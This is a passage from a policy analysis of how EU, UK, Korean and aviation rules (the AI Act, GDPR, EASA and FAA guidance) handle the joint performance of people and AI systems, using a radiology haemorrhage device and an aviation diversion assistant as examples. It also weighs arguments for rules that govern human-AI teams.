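Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the same experiment as an example of the automation bias provision failing. He argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and uses the argument to support a model of liability contracts. He is probably right about inspections that rely on documents, but his general claim is too strong. The knee experiment measured how well clinicians resisted wrong advice, and a regulator could ask for a similar test, although Article 14 does not require it to.

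Adding a person to the process does not necessarily exempt a system from these rules. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification would keep a system in the high-risk class if that person could not in practice overturn its output.

Article 14 sets a requirement for people and AI as a team in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement specifies how the people and the system must reach a decision, but it does not require evidence that the two people catch false matches. Article 14 has no equivalent for medical devices.

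### Article 26: duties on the hospital

Article 26 is binding on the deployer, so it reaches the organisation that decides who reads the scans and how much time they have. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital would have to:

- use the device according to the manufacturer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
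- make sure that any input data it controls suits the device's purpose
- monitor how the device operates, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the device presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
- report serious incidents immediately.

These duties cover the overseer's competence and the device's operation, but not the results that the two achieve together.

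The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A hospital could appoint a senior radiologist to audit diagnoses, or it could name the radiologist who reads each scan as the overseer. In the second case, the same person would hold both of the roles that Baum and Laux consider risky to combine.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the manufacturer's instructions for use and base its monitoring on them. If the instructions told hospitals to audit a sample of the scans that radiologists had read with the device, that audit would be compulsory. If they covered only software checks, the hospital could do only those. A manufacturer may prefer short instructions, since a demanding audit makes a device harder to sell.

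The logs would help with an audit, but the hospital would need other records too. The logs should show the score the device gave each scan. To work out how often radiologists wrongly reject the device's findings or catch what it missed, the hospital would also need each radiologist's conclusion and the patient's eventual diagnosis, which it probably keeps in other systems.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. When a radiologist misses a faint bleed after seeing a low score from the device, the case looks like an ordinary human error. Staff would need to compare many scans to tell that the device was making such errors more common. Article 26 doesn't require that comparison, so the hospital might never recognise that it had anything to report.

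Oversight can also suffer when the provider lacks information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance staff on a hypothetical system that reads CVs and scores applicants with another company's general-purpose AI model. The provider, which is the company that builds the recruitment system, must meet the Act's requirements but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Recruiters may then struggle to oversee the scores. A hospital could face the same problem with software that uses a general-purpose model to draft radiology reports.

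The Act addresses this by requiring the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking this duty. Better information about the model would help a hospital oversee it, but would not show how radiologists perform with it.

### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 already binds providers and deployers of all AI systems. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union said it made the change because strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on small companies in particular.

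The hospital still has to take account of what its staff already know, where they will use the system and which patients it will affect. So giving its radiologists a general online course about chatbots might be a poor way to comply. But no one has to test what the radiologists learn from a course, or whether they read scans better afterwards.

The weaker wording of Article 4 probably matters less for human-AI teams than it first appears. The article regulates only one part of the team, the human. Deliberately wrong suggestions still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so officials have little reason to rely on training alone.

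### Data protection and meaningful human involvement

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, with tighter limits where the decision uses health data. The duty binds the organisation that controls the data, here the hospital.

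Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person takes part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns a person's ability to correct the system. Baum and Laux warn that EU legal debate often treats the two as the same. An arrangement could satisfy Article 22 but fail Article 14 if, for example, a radiologist must sign every report without the information needed to spot the device's errors.

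Courts may look at how much the person relies on the system. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, a haemorrhage score that radiologists almost always follow might count as the decision, even if a radiologist's name is on the report. But it is uncertain how far the court's reasoning extends from lending to medicine.

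The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* brought into full effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from banning automated decisions with exceptions to allowing them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

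The UK change makes less difference to hospitals because stricter conditions remain for health data. A significant decision that uses such data can be solely automated only if the patient has given explicit consent, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Hospitals that want to avoid these conditions have a strong reason to keep their radiologists meaningfully involved.

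The Act does not fully define meaningful involvement. It only requires anyone assessing it to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, requires involvement to be active and not tokenistic. A radiologist who signs reports without looking at the scans would presumably fail that test.

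Organisations sometimes misjudge their own arrangements. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO found that many employers described their automated recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, when there was often no meaningful human involvement. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Radiologists may be more careful than busy recruiters, since they are personally accountable to a professional regulator. But the findings suggest that a regulator should not accept an organisation's own description of what its staff contribute.

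Even a strict test of involvement would not prevent a radiologist from missing a faint bleed after seeing a low score, because the radiologist was meaningfully involved. Data protection law can ensure that a person contributes to the decision, but it does not require anyone to check whether this improves the decision.

UK ministers can specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to exclude arrangements that give staff only a few seconds for each case. This would partly tie the test to how people work in practice, but it would affect only whether the restrictions and safeguards apply and would not set a standard of accuracy.

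The same Act sets a lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. It counts a decision as entirely automated only if no human being has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it, so a decision falls outside the definition if someone could have intervened, even if nobody did.

### Medical-device guidance that names the team

Medical-device regulators have come closest to a requirement for human-AI teams, but only in non-binding guidance. In 2021 the UK's MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada published ten principles for developing devices that use machine learning. Principle 7 of the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is titled "Focus is placed on the performance of the human-AI team". Where a person is "in the loop", developers should consider how the team performs, not only how the model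 performs in isolation. Under Principle 8, tests should also take account of how the team will use the device.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from many countries work on common approaches, issued a new version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Its Principle 7 is broader than the original. It no longer begins with the condition about a person in the loop, and it covers patients and caregivers as well as health professionals. Under this principle, developers should assess the device in its intended setting and workflow, and consider users' skills, their understanding of the output, and possible over-reliance and errors, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse.

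Principle 10 in the 2021 version warned that retraining a model could affect its safety and performance "as it is used by the human-AI team". The 2025 version keeps the warning but drops the reference to the team. The change may be only editorial, since the principle still calls for monitoring in real-world use. But it makes the guidance less explicit about checking the team again after an update, when a radiologist's habits may no longer suit the device.

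Principle 7 is useful to an official because it shows that regulators in several countries already accept the basic idea. But the IMDRF describes its principles as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. They set no minimum level of performance and specify no test method. They also concern device development, so they are meant for manufacturers rather than hospitals. A manufacturer could follow principle 7 by testing the device with experienced radiologists in good conditions, and the results might be a poor guide to how a hospital's least experienced staff would perform with it on a night shift.

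### Monitoring the driver

UN Regulation 171 requires driver control assistance systems to respond to the driver's behaviour as it happens. These systems help to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible for the car. The regulation is binding on manufacturers that seek approval for such systems in countries that apply it under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicles. The United States is not a party to that agreement.

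The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as where they are looking and whether their hands are on the wheel. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give increasingly urgent warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the system must try to bring the car safely to a stop. Manufacturers must also monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authority that approved it.

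Regulation 171's monitoring requirement is formally a component rule, since the manufacturer has to build the monitoring into the car. But it regulates the human-AI team more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does. Article 14 requires a provider to help people stay aware of automation bias but leaves it to them to act on that awareness, whereas Regulation 171 requires the car to act when the driver stops paying attention.

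A similar rule for the haemorrhage device might require it to warn a radiologist who spent very little time on scans with low scores. This rule would be harder to justify than the one for cars, because an experienced radiologist may have good reason to read a clear scan quickly, while a driver who looks away from the road for long is plainly at risk. Frequent warnings could also distract the radiologist.

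People can also pay attention and still perform badly. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study were examining the images, but when they used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Checking only whether they were looking at the screen would not have revealed the problem. Regulation 171 has the same limit, since a driver can watch the road and still react too late because they expect the car to brake.

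### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers many sectors and sets extra duties for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. These "high-impact AI" systems include AI in medical devices. Businesses that provide them must arrange for human management and supervision. They must also have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the system's results, measures to protect users and records of what they have done.

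These duties are binding, but they apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A hospital that only uses the haemorrhage device to diagnose patients may count as a user instead, and its suppliers would then have to arrange supervision. This would weaken a team requirement, because suppliers do not control how a hospital's radiologists work. The Act states the supervision duty in general terms and sets no standard for how well the supervisor and the AI must perform together.

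### Coverage and gaps for the scan example

The table shows how these rules apply to a hospital that starts using a new haemorrhage device after August 2028. It compares an EU hospital with a UK one because the AI Act does not apply to UK hospitals. "Guidance" means the IMDRF's non-binding principles.

| Possible requirement | EU hospital | UK hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists can understand the device's limits and override it | Covered: Article 14 binds the manufacturer | Guidance on clear information for users |
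| Radiologists know about automation bias | Covered: Article 14, with general support from Article 4 | Guidance on assessing over-reliance |
| A trained person with authority oversees the device | Covered: Article 26 binds the hospital | Gap |
| A person makes a real contribution to significant decisions | Largely covered: Article 22 of the GDPR | Largely covered: Articles 22A to 22D |
| The hospital keeps the device's logs and reports serious incidents | Covered: Article 26 | Gap |
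| The manufacturer tests radiologists and the device together | Guidance; arguable under Article 14 | Guidance |
| The hospital measures how its own radiologists perform with the device | Gap, unless the manufacturer's instructions require it | Gap |
| The team reaches a minimum level of joint performance | Gap | Gap |
| The hospital checks the team again when staff, workload or skills change | Gap, unless the manufacturer's instructions require it | Gap |

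The same proposal could therefore duplicate existing law in one place and fill a gap in another. A rule that made hospitals appoint a competent overseer would repeat Article 26 in the EU, and hospitals there would have to prove the same thing twice. In the UK, the rule would be new to AI law, although it might overlap with hospitals' existing duties on staffing and patient safety.

Other laws may fill some of the gaps in the table. Medical-device law, for example, has its own requirements for clinical evidence, which regulators can use to ask a manufacturer for a study of clinicians using its device. The remaining gap is therefore likely to be widest after the sale, when a hospital uses the device with its own staff and workload. EU lawmakers may have accepted some of that gap deliberately, since Article 26 protects each deployer's freedom to organise oversight in its own way.

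## How European aviation regulates human-AI teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft, has made human-AI teaming a formal category of AI. The category has design objectives for how the person and the AI share work. But EASA has so far published these objectives only in guidance and a proposal, so manufacturers and airlines have no general legal duty to follow them.

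### Three levels of AI, each in two parts

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA sorts AI systems by who makes decisions and who carries them out.

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person, with the AI's help in gathering or analysing information |
| 1B | Human cognitive assistance | The person, with the AI's help in choosing what to do |
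| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The person and the AI, with a fixed division of tasks |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | The person and the AI, with tasks that can move between them during the work |
| 3A | Advanced automation | The AI, with a person as a safeguard |
| 3B | Advanced automation | The AI, without supervision |

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype assistant for crews who have to land elsewhere because bad weather has closed an airport. It weighs factors such as runway length, remaining fuel and passengers' connections. A diversion assistant that only ranks airports, leaving the crew to enter the new route, belongs at Level 1B. It moves up to Level 2 if it can also carry out actions automatically, such as loading the route into the aircraft's computer.

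The division of tasks can change during the flight at 2B but not at 2A. In cooperation (2A), the AI helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal and keeps to tasks that the designers assigned in advance. In collaboration (2B), the two share a goal and can reassign tasks as conditions change, which requires good communication and a shared understanding of the situation. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Even at 2B, the AI can take on only tasks from a set that the designers have fixed.

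At Level 2, the person has full oversight and can override the AI at any time. A system reaches Level 3 when it has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and the person either monitors it remotely or plays no part.

EASA treats accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2, the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", while Level 3 will require rethinking who is accountable. This could be hard on the pilot in the descent example, who would answer for the aircraft's speed without controlling the throttles. The arrangement is fair only if the pilot can notice a fault and take over in time, and the experiments on clinicians suggest that regulators shouldn't assume this. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggested that authorities ask whether the person's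 expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

The haemorrhage device would belong at Level 1, because the radiologist makes the diagnosis and takes any action that follows. EASA's teaming category therefore excludes the most common kind of team in the research, in which the AI advises and a person decides. EASA has human-factors guidance for Level 1, for example on explaining the AI's output. A system must be able to act to enter Level 2, so one that only advises stays at Level 1, however strongly its advice affects the person's judgement.

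The terms are still changing. EASA's 2026 paper adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting with the end user or influencing decisions. It also renames Level 2 from "human-AI teaming" to "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", though it keeps the same two kinds of work. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) describes a workshop where designers of digital assistants for aviation asked whether to aim for a teammate or a mere tool. It also concludes that current automation is not advanced enough for effective teaming. Level 2B may therefore apply more to future systems than to anything now in cockpits.

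### What a developer has to show at Level 2

EASA's guidance consists of numbered objectives for the applicant, usually the company that wants approval for a system. Several of the first ones require the applicant to describe the team:

- CO-01: list the intended end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including the "level of teaming with the AI-based system"
- CO-02: identify the goals and main tasks that each user will pursue with the system
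- CO-04: document how the system will operate, including how the users and the AI divide the tasks.

For the diversion assistant, the applicant would have to state what training it expects of the pilots and who does what once the weather closes the airport. The scenarios under CO-04 should include cases where the AI does not perform as expected. These descriptions help a regulator see assumptions about people that might go unstated in a product test. But an applicant could meet all three objectives without measuring how often crews using the assistant choose a safe airport, so the descriptions are not evidence that the team works.

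A separate set of objectives deals with human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. It covers explanations for end users, teaming, style of interaction, error management and failure management. Explanations must suit the user's situation in detail and timing. A crew low on fuel may need to know only that a runway is too short, while an accident investigator will want far more detail.

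Level 2B places more demands on teaming than 2A. EASA expects Level 2 systems to represent the situation, make clear how they work and adapt to the user. Communication matters most at 2B, because the pilot and the AI can't safely exchange tasks in flight unless both have up-to-date information about who is doing what. It matters less at 2A because the division of tasks is fixed. EASA does not expect the pilot and the AI to share a representation of the situation at that level.

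The objectives also depend on safety criticality, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level: A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. EASA varies the depth of its AI assurance and human-factors objectives with both the AI level and the assurance level. However, the opening analysis, which includes the three objectives above and assessments of safety, security and ethics, applies in full to every system.

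EASA also limits which systems it will accept at first. If the AI learned from labelled examples, the AI part of a system may not contain anything at assurance level A or B. If it learned from unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. These limits may exclude many of the systems that most need a check on teamwork. An AI that managed speed during a descent, for example, might well fall into level A or B. The first Level 2 systems approved will therefore probably do less critical work.

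### Air traffic control and the definition of a system

In air traffic control, binding EU rules already require an assessment that covers people and equipment together. Under EASA's objective CO-03, applicants should define their system using the definition from their own part of aviation. A common engineering standard for aircraft defines a system as a combination of inter-related items that perform a function. In air traffic management, the "functional system" in Regulation (EU) 2017/373 includes staff and procedures as well as equipment.

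Under this regulation, an air traffic services provider that changes its functional system must carry out a safety assessment, and the authority's approval covers the complete change. A control centre introducing an AI assistant would therefore have to consider the controllers and their procedures as well as the software. The centre might also have to reassess the arrangement if it later changed how controllers used the assistant, because changes to procedures and personnel count too.

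This comes closer than anything in the AI Act to the rule that hospitals lack. It binds the organisation that uses the AI, and it also applies to conventional software, so nobody has to decide whether the AI is a teammate. But the definition itself doesn't set a standard for how well controllers and software must perform together.

### From guidance to law

EASA's work on AI includes voluntary guidance and proposals for rules. The proposals have no legal force until the responsible body adopts them. The table shows each document's status in September 2026.

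| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (Levels 1 and 2) | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (general requirements) | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed, EASA's responses pending |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (adds Level 3) | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed |
| Second proposal (requirements for each part of aviation) | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published |

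Issue 02 is voluntary, but it already affects some approvals. EASA reports that it applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual project. Applicants in those projects therefore have to take Issue 02's objectives seriously. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

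NPA 2025-07 is a Notice of Proposed Amendment, the document in which EASA consults the public on new rules. It proposes specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's industry article *Navigating the Runway*, these requirements are high-level and technology-neutral, and they leave existing rules for each sector unchanged. The second proposal matters because it would write the general requirements into those sector rules, in areas such as aircraft design and air traffic management. EASA's announcements and the trade publication Unmanned Airspace both described these two stages. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal was still to come.

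Proposed Issue 03, a separate document, extends EASA's guidance to advanced automation and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so Level 3 systems are further from binding rules than teaming systems are.

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. Under this amendment, the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14 on human oversight. Manufacturers then have to follow the aviation rules, whereas Article 14 will directly bind the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device. EASA presents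 NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2.

This route lets EASA go beyond the AI Act, and it has done so by adding objectives on teaming, which Article 14 does not mention. But Article 108 does not carry over the deployer duties in Article 26, because Article 26 is in Section 3. Any similar duty on an airline must come from aviation's own rules, which EASA also plans to work on. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, which cover air operations and the licensing of pilots and air traffic controllers as well as aircraft design. A single rulemaking project can therefore deal with both the person and the AI, whereas UK medicine has separate regulators for each.

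### Kirwan's 165 requirements

EASA's objectives describe what an approval should cover, but designers may need more detailed instructions. Kirwan, who works at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, drew up 165 non-binding human-factors requirements for aviation teams. They cover eight areas, from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready to use the system. The list is broader than a regulator's because it includes working practices, staff competence and well-being, which can affect whether people detect the AI's errors.

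Kirwan argues for new requirements partly by pointing to aviation's experience with glass cockpits, which replaced dials with electronic displays. Their introduction at first led to a series of accidents in which automation played a part. Designers learned from such accidents and improved human-factors requirements over decades, but Kirwan doubts that this gradual method can keep up with AI.

The EU-funded HAIKU project applied the requirements to three prototypes:

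- a cockpit assistant that directs a single pilot's attention to the right instruments after a sudden event has startled them
- the diversion assistant, with which the crew negotiate over where to land
- an assistant for a remote control tower, which does repetitive tasks and can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them.

Licensed pilots and controllers used the prototypes in realistic simulations. Kirwan judged the requirements by whether they led to new insights and design improvements that convinced the project teams. He concluded that design teams found the approach acceptable and that it could work at different design stages and levels of AI autonomy.

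This is encouraging evidence that designers can use the requirements, but it does little to show that the requirements make flying safer. A project team may find a suggestion convincing even if it has no effect on pilots' errors. The same project also produced and tested the requirements, and Kirwan describes his review of earlier human-factors research as inevitably somewhat subjective. A stronger test would have other designers build the same assistant with and without the requirements, then compare how crews perform with each version.

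The requirements may also need to cover large language models. Kirwan left them out on the ground that EU law bars them from safety-critical systems, but the AI Act contains no such general ban, and EASA intends to cover them in its guidance. These models could make an assistant much easier to talk to, but they would also make it easier to mistake for a person.

### The FAA's approach: treat AI as a tool

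The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen not to make human-AI teaming a category. One of the seven principles in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". In the FAA's view, AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions".

The FAA gives two safety reasons for this. First, human-like language blurs responsibility. In the FAA's view, when automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer, and never to the AI. Second, pilots need to understand how a system operates and fails. AI fails differently from a human colleague, so a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect the wrong kind of error or try to reason with it.

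These concerns don't necessarily rule out EASA's approach. EASA also holds people accountable, and it notes that AI has no situation awareness in the human sense, though it uses the phrase for convenience. But for a Level 2 system, EASA stresses that the pilot remains accountable for the operation, while the FAA stresses the designer's responsibility for whatever the automation does. These positions are compatible, but after an accident in which the AI set the wrong speed, investigators might start with the pilot under EASA's approach and with the designer under the FAA's.

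The FAA's roadmap treats problems between people and automation as human-factors issues rather than AI issues, unless AI brings risks that other automation might not. This exception could be wide, because an assistant whose reasoning pilots can't follow, or which swaps tasks with them in flight, might well bring such risks. The FAA has also published AI-specific advice for the systems it runs itself, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025).

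The general approach appears unchanged in 2026. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA issued draft guidance in August on touchscreens and voice commands in cockpits. The guidance treats them as human-factors questions about cockpit controls. The 2024 roadmap planned for papers setting out stable policy on particular uses of AI by early 2026, but gave no date for more general guidance.

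Until such policy exists, the FAA mostly works out its requirements project by project, in documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, describe an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace system that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network and gave the FAA evidence on the network's design, training data and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy existing rules.

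The companies and the FAA chose this system as a trial because it was at assurance level D. It only gives advice, and a pilot is always there to judge it. Bezzecchi and colleagues' list of evidence does not include how often pilots reject a bad recommendation. That omission is probably acceptable for advice on cruising altitude, which a pilot usually has time to consider. Relying on the pilot would be harder to justify for an assistant that advised a startled pilot in an emergency, because the pilot's presence would reduce the risk only if the pilot could still spot a mistake.

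### The same assistant under both regulators

The table shows how the two agencies' demands would differ for a company that wanted both to approve a Level 2B diversion assistant. The EASA column reflects the agency's current guidance, which is not binding.

| Evidence about | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Users' roles, expected expertise and shared tasks | Which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements belong to the system |
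| The crew's understanding | Explanations that suit the crew's situation | Whether pilots understand how the system operates and fails |
| Communication and changes of task | Specific teaming objectives | Existing human-factors rules, plus any risk that is new with AI |
| Accuracy of the model | How the company prepared the data and trained and tested the model | How the finished model behaves |

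EASA and the FAA disagree most clearly about how to show that the model works. EASA's guidance follows the whole development process, with objectives for the quality of the training data and for how well the model handles new situations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about too much emphasis on process and wants measurements of the deployed model, including its precision, its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. A company could use much of the same testing for both agencies, but would have to organise and supplement it differently for each.

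A joint standard could reduce this duplication. An international working group, with both agencies taking part, was due to publish one in mid-2026 for systems at assurance levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would benefit from a single process, warn that without agreement, applicants may have to certify systems twice, at a cost that could keep useful AI out of aircraft. The concern is reasonable because aircraft and their equipment are sold worldwide. The standard covers how developers build and check machine learning, so it would not by itself settle how to assess the crew and the assistant together.

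How much EASA and the FAA differ over teamwork depends on what the assistant does. If it only ranked airports, EASA would place it at Level 1, and both agencies would mainly want to know whether pilots understood its advice and its limits. If it negotiated with the crew and took over tasks during the diversion, EASA would expect the company to show that the assistant communicated well enough to share the work. The FAA would be more likely to ask whether the conversation misled pilots about what the assistant could do. A fluent, human-like voice could therefore help the company's case with EASA but complicate it with the FAA.

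One set of simulator trials might satisfy both agencies. The company could have crews fly diversions with the assistant, include cases where its advice was wrong, and record whether the crews noticed and who was controlling each task at the time. The FAA could ask for such trials without calling the crew and the assistant a team, because it could treat over-reliance on the assistant as a human-factors problem. EASA's category makes such a request more likely, but neither the objectives described above nor the FAA's roadmap sets a minimum for how often the crew and the assistant must choose a safe airport.

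## Deciding whether teams need rules of their own

Existing law seldom requires anyone to check how well people and AI perform together, but that gap alone does not justify a new rule. Rules cost money to follow and enforce, and a bad one can reassure the public without making anyone safer. Officials have to decide whether a rule for teams would prevent harm that rules covering people and AI separately miss, and whether a cheaper measure would also prevent it.

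### Failures that arise between the parts

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that the law should regulate the human-machine system as a whole. They describe a common mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's inflexibility and expect to get the strengths of both, when the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. For example, a slow reviewer may hold up a fast system, while the system's speed leaves the reviewer no time to think.

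They support this with accidents in which neither the person nor the machine was the whole problem. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff uncovered the reactor core by mistake while responding to a mechanical failure. One instrument wrongly showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had often gone wrong, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed some safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to another station without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was too small to spot.

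The captain's distrust of the system was reasonable, but it contributed to the collision. Neither testing the software in its normal mode nor examining the captain's seamanship would have revealed this danger.

One reply is that changing one part can often fix a failure between two parts. A water-level gauge might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and a larger notice the collision. After Three Mile Island, US regulators adopted a component rule requiring applicants for certain reactors to submit a control-room design based on human-factors principles. These accidents therefore show that someone should examine people and machines together, but not that the law must set a condition on their joint performance.

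The reply is weaker when nobody knows which part to change. In the knee MRI experiment, for example, warnings did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians. In such a case, a regulator could set the result it wants and let the hospital and the manufacturer work out how to achieve it.

US rail regulation combines the two approaches. It sets detailed rules for components, such as a limit of seven colours on an operator's display. It also calls for companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. A hospital could do the same by recording how many of the device's misses it expects radiologists to catch, and then checking how many they do catch.

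Crootof and colleagues present rail, nuclear power and medical devices as successes, but they cite what the rules require, not how accident rates changed. They also caution that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where mistakes do not threaten lives.

### Who answers for the joint result

Another argument for team requirements is that separate duties can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues criticized the EU's 2021 draft AI Act for this, because it required providers to design systems for oversight but required users only to follow the instructions. The final Act partly fixes the problem by giving deployers their own oversight duties in Article 26, but it still makes nobody answerable for the joint result.

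When no organisation is responsible for the team, the person closest to the accident often takes the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". In Elish's account, which Crootof and colleagues quote, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. After the McCain collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

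A person can have formal authority to overrule a system and still have little freedom to do so. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. NarxCare is one such algorithm, and the company behind it insists that its score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing. Giving the doctor an override button would not remove that threat. Measuring how often doctors overrule wrong scores could expose the problem, but the states would have to change how they enforce the law to solve it.

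Crootof and colleagues accept that users can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A radiologist who signs reports without opening the scans should not be able to blame the device. A rule addressed to "the team" could also spread responsibility so widely that nobody felt bound by it. A team requirement therefore needs to place its duty on a named organisation, which in the scan example would usually be the hospital.

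### Reviewers in name only

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without explaining what the person does. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

The law can reward organisations for mentioning a person without explaining what that person does. An organisation can add a reviewer to try to avoid the data protection rules on solely automated decisions. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have added another incentive by excluding systems in which a person played a role.

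A team requirement would make humanwashing harder, because the organisation would have to show what the reviewer contributes. A hospital that relied on radiologists to catch the device's errors would need to know how many they caught.

Ben Green starts from the same problem but draws a more sceptical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warns, in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, that they let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule because it makes a tool that nobody should use look legitimate.

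Green's objection is strong against rules that only require a person to be present, but weaker against a team requirement, which an organisation can meet only by producing results. Crootof and colleagues report that Green himself wants policymakers to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and then agencies or vendors to test, before adoption, whether people can work with it well, which would be a kind of team requirement.

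Part of the objection still applies, because a team could pass an accuracy test for a use that people have other good reasons to reject. Crootof and colleagues consider a rule requiring police to have a person check facial recognition matches. The reviewer might prevent some wrongful arrests, but would not reduce the power that mass surveillance gives the police. Passing a team test should therefore never count as permission to use a system. Legislators or regulators need to decide separately whether the use is acceptable.

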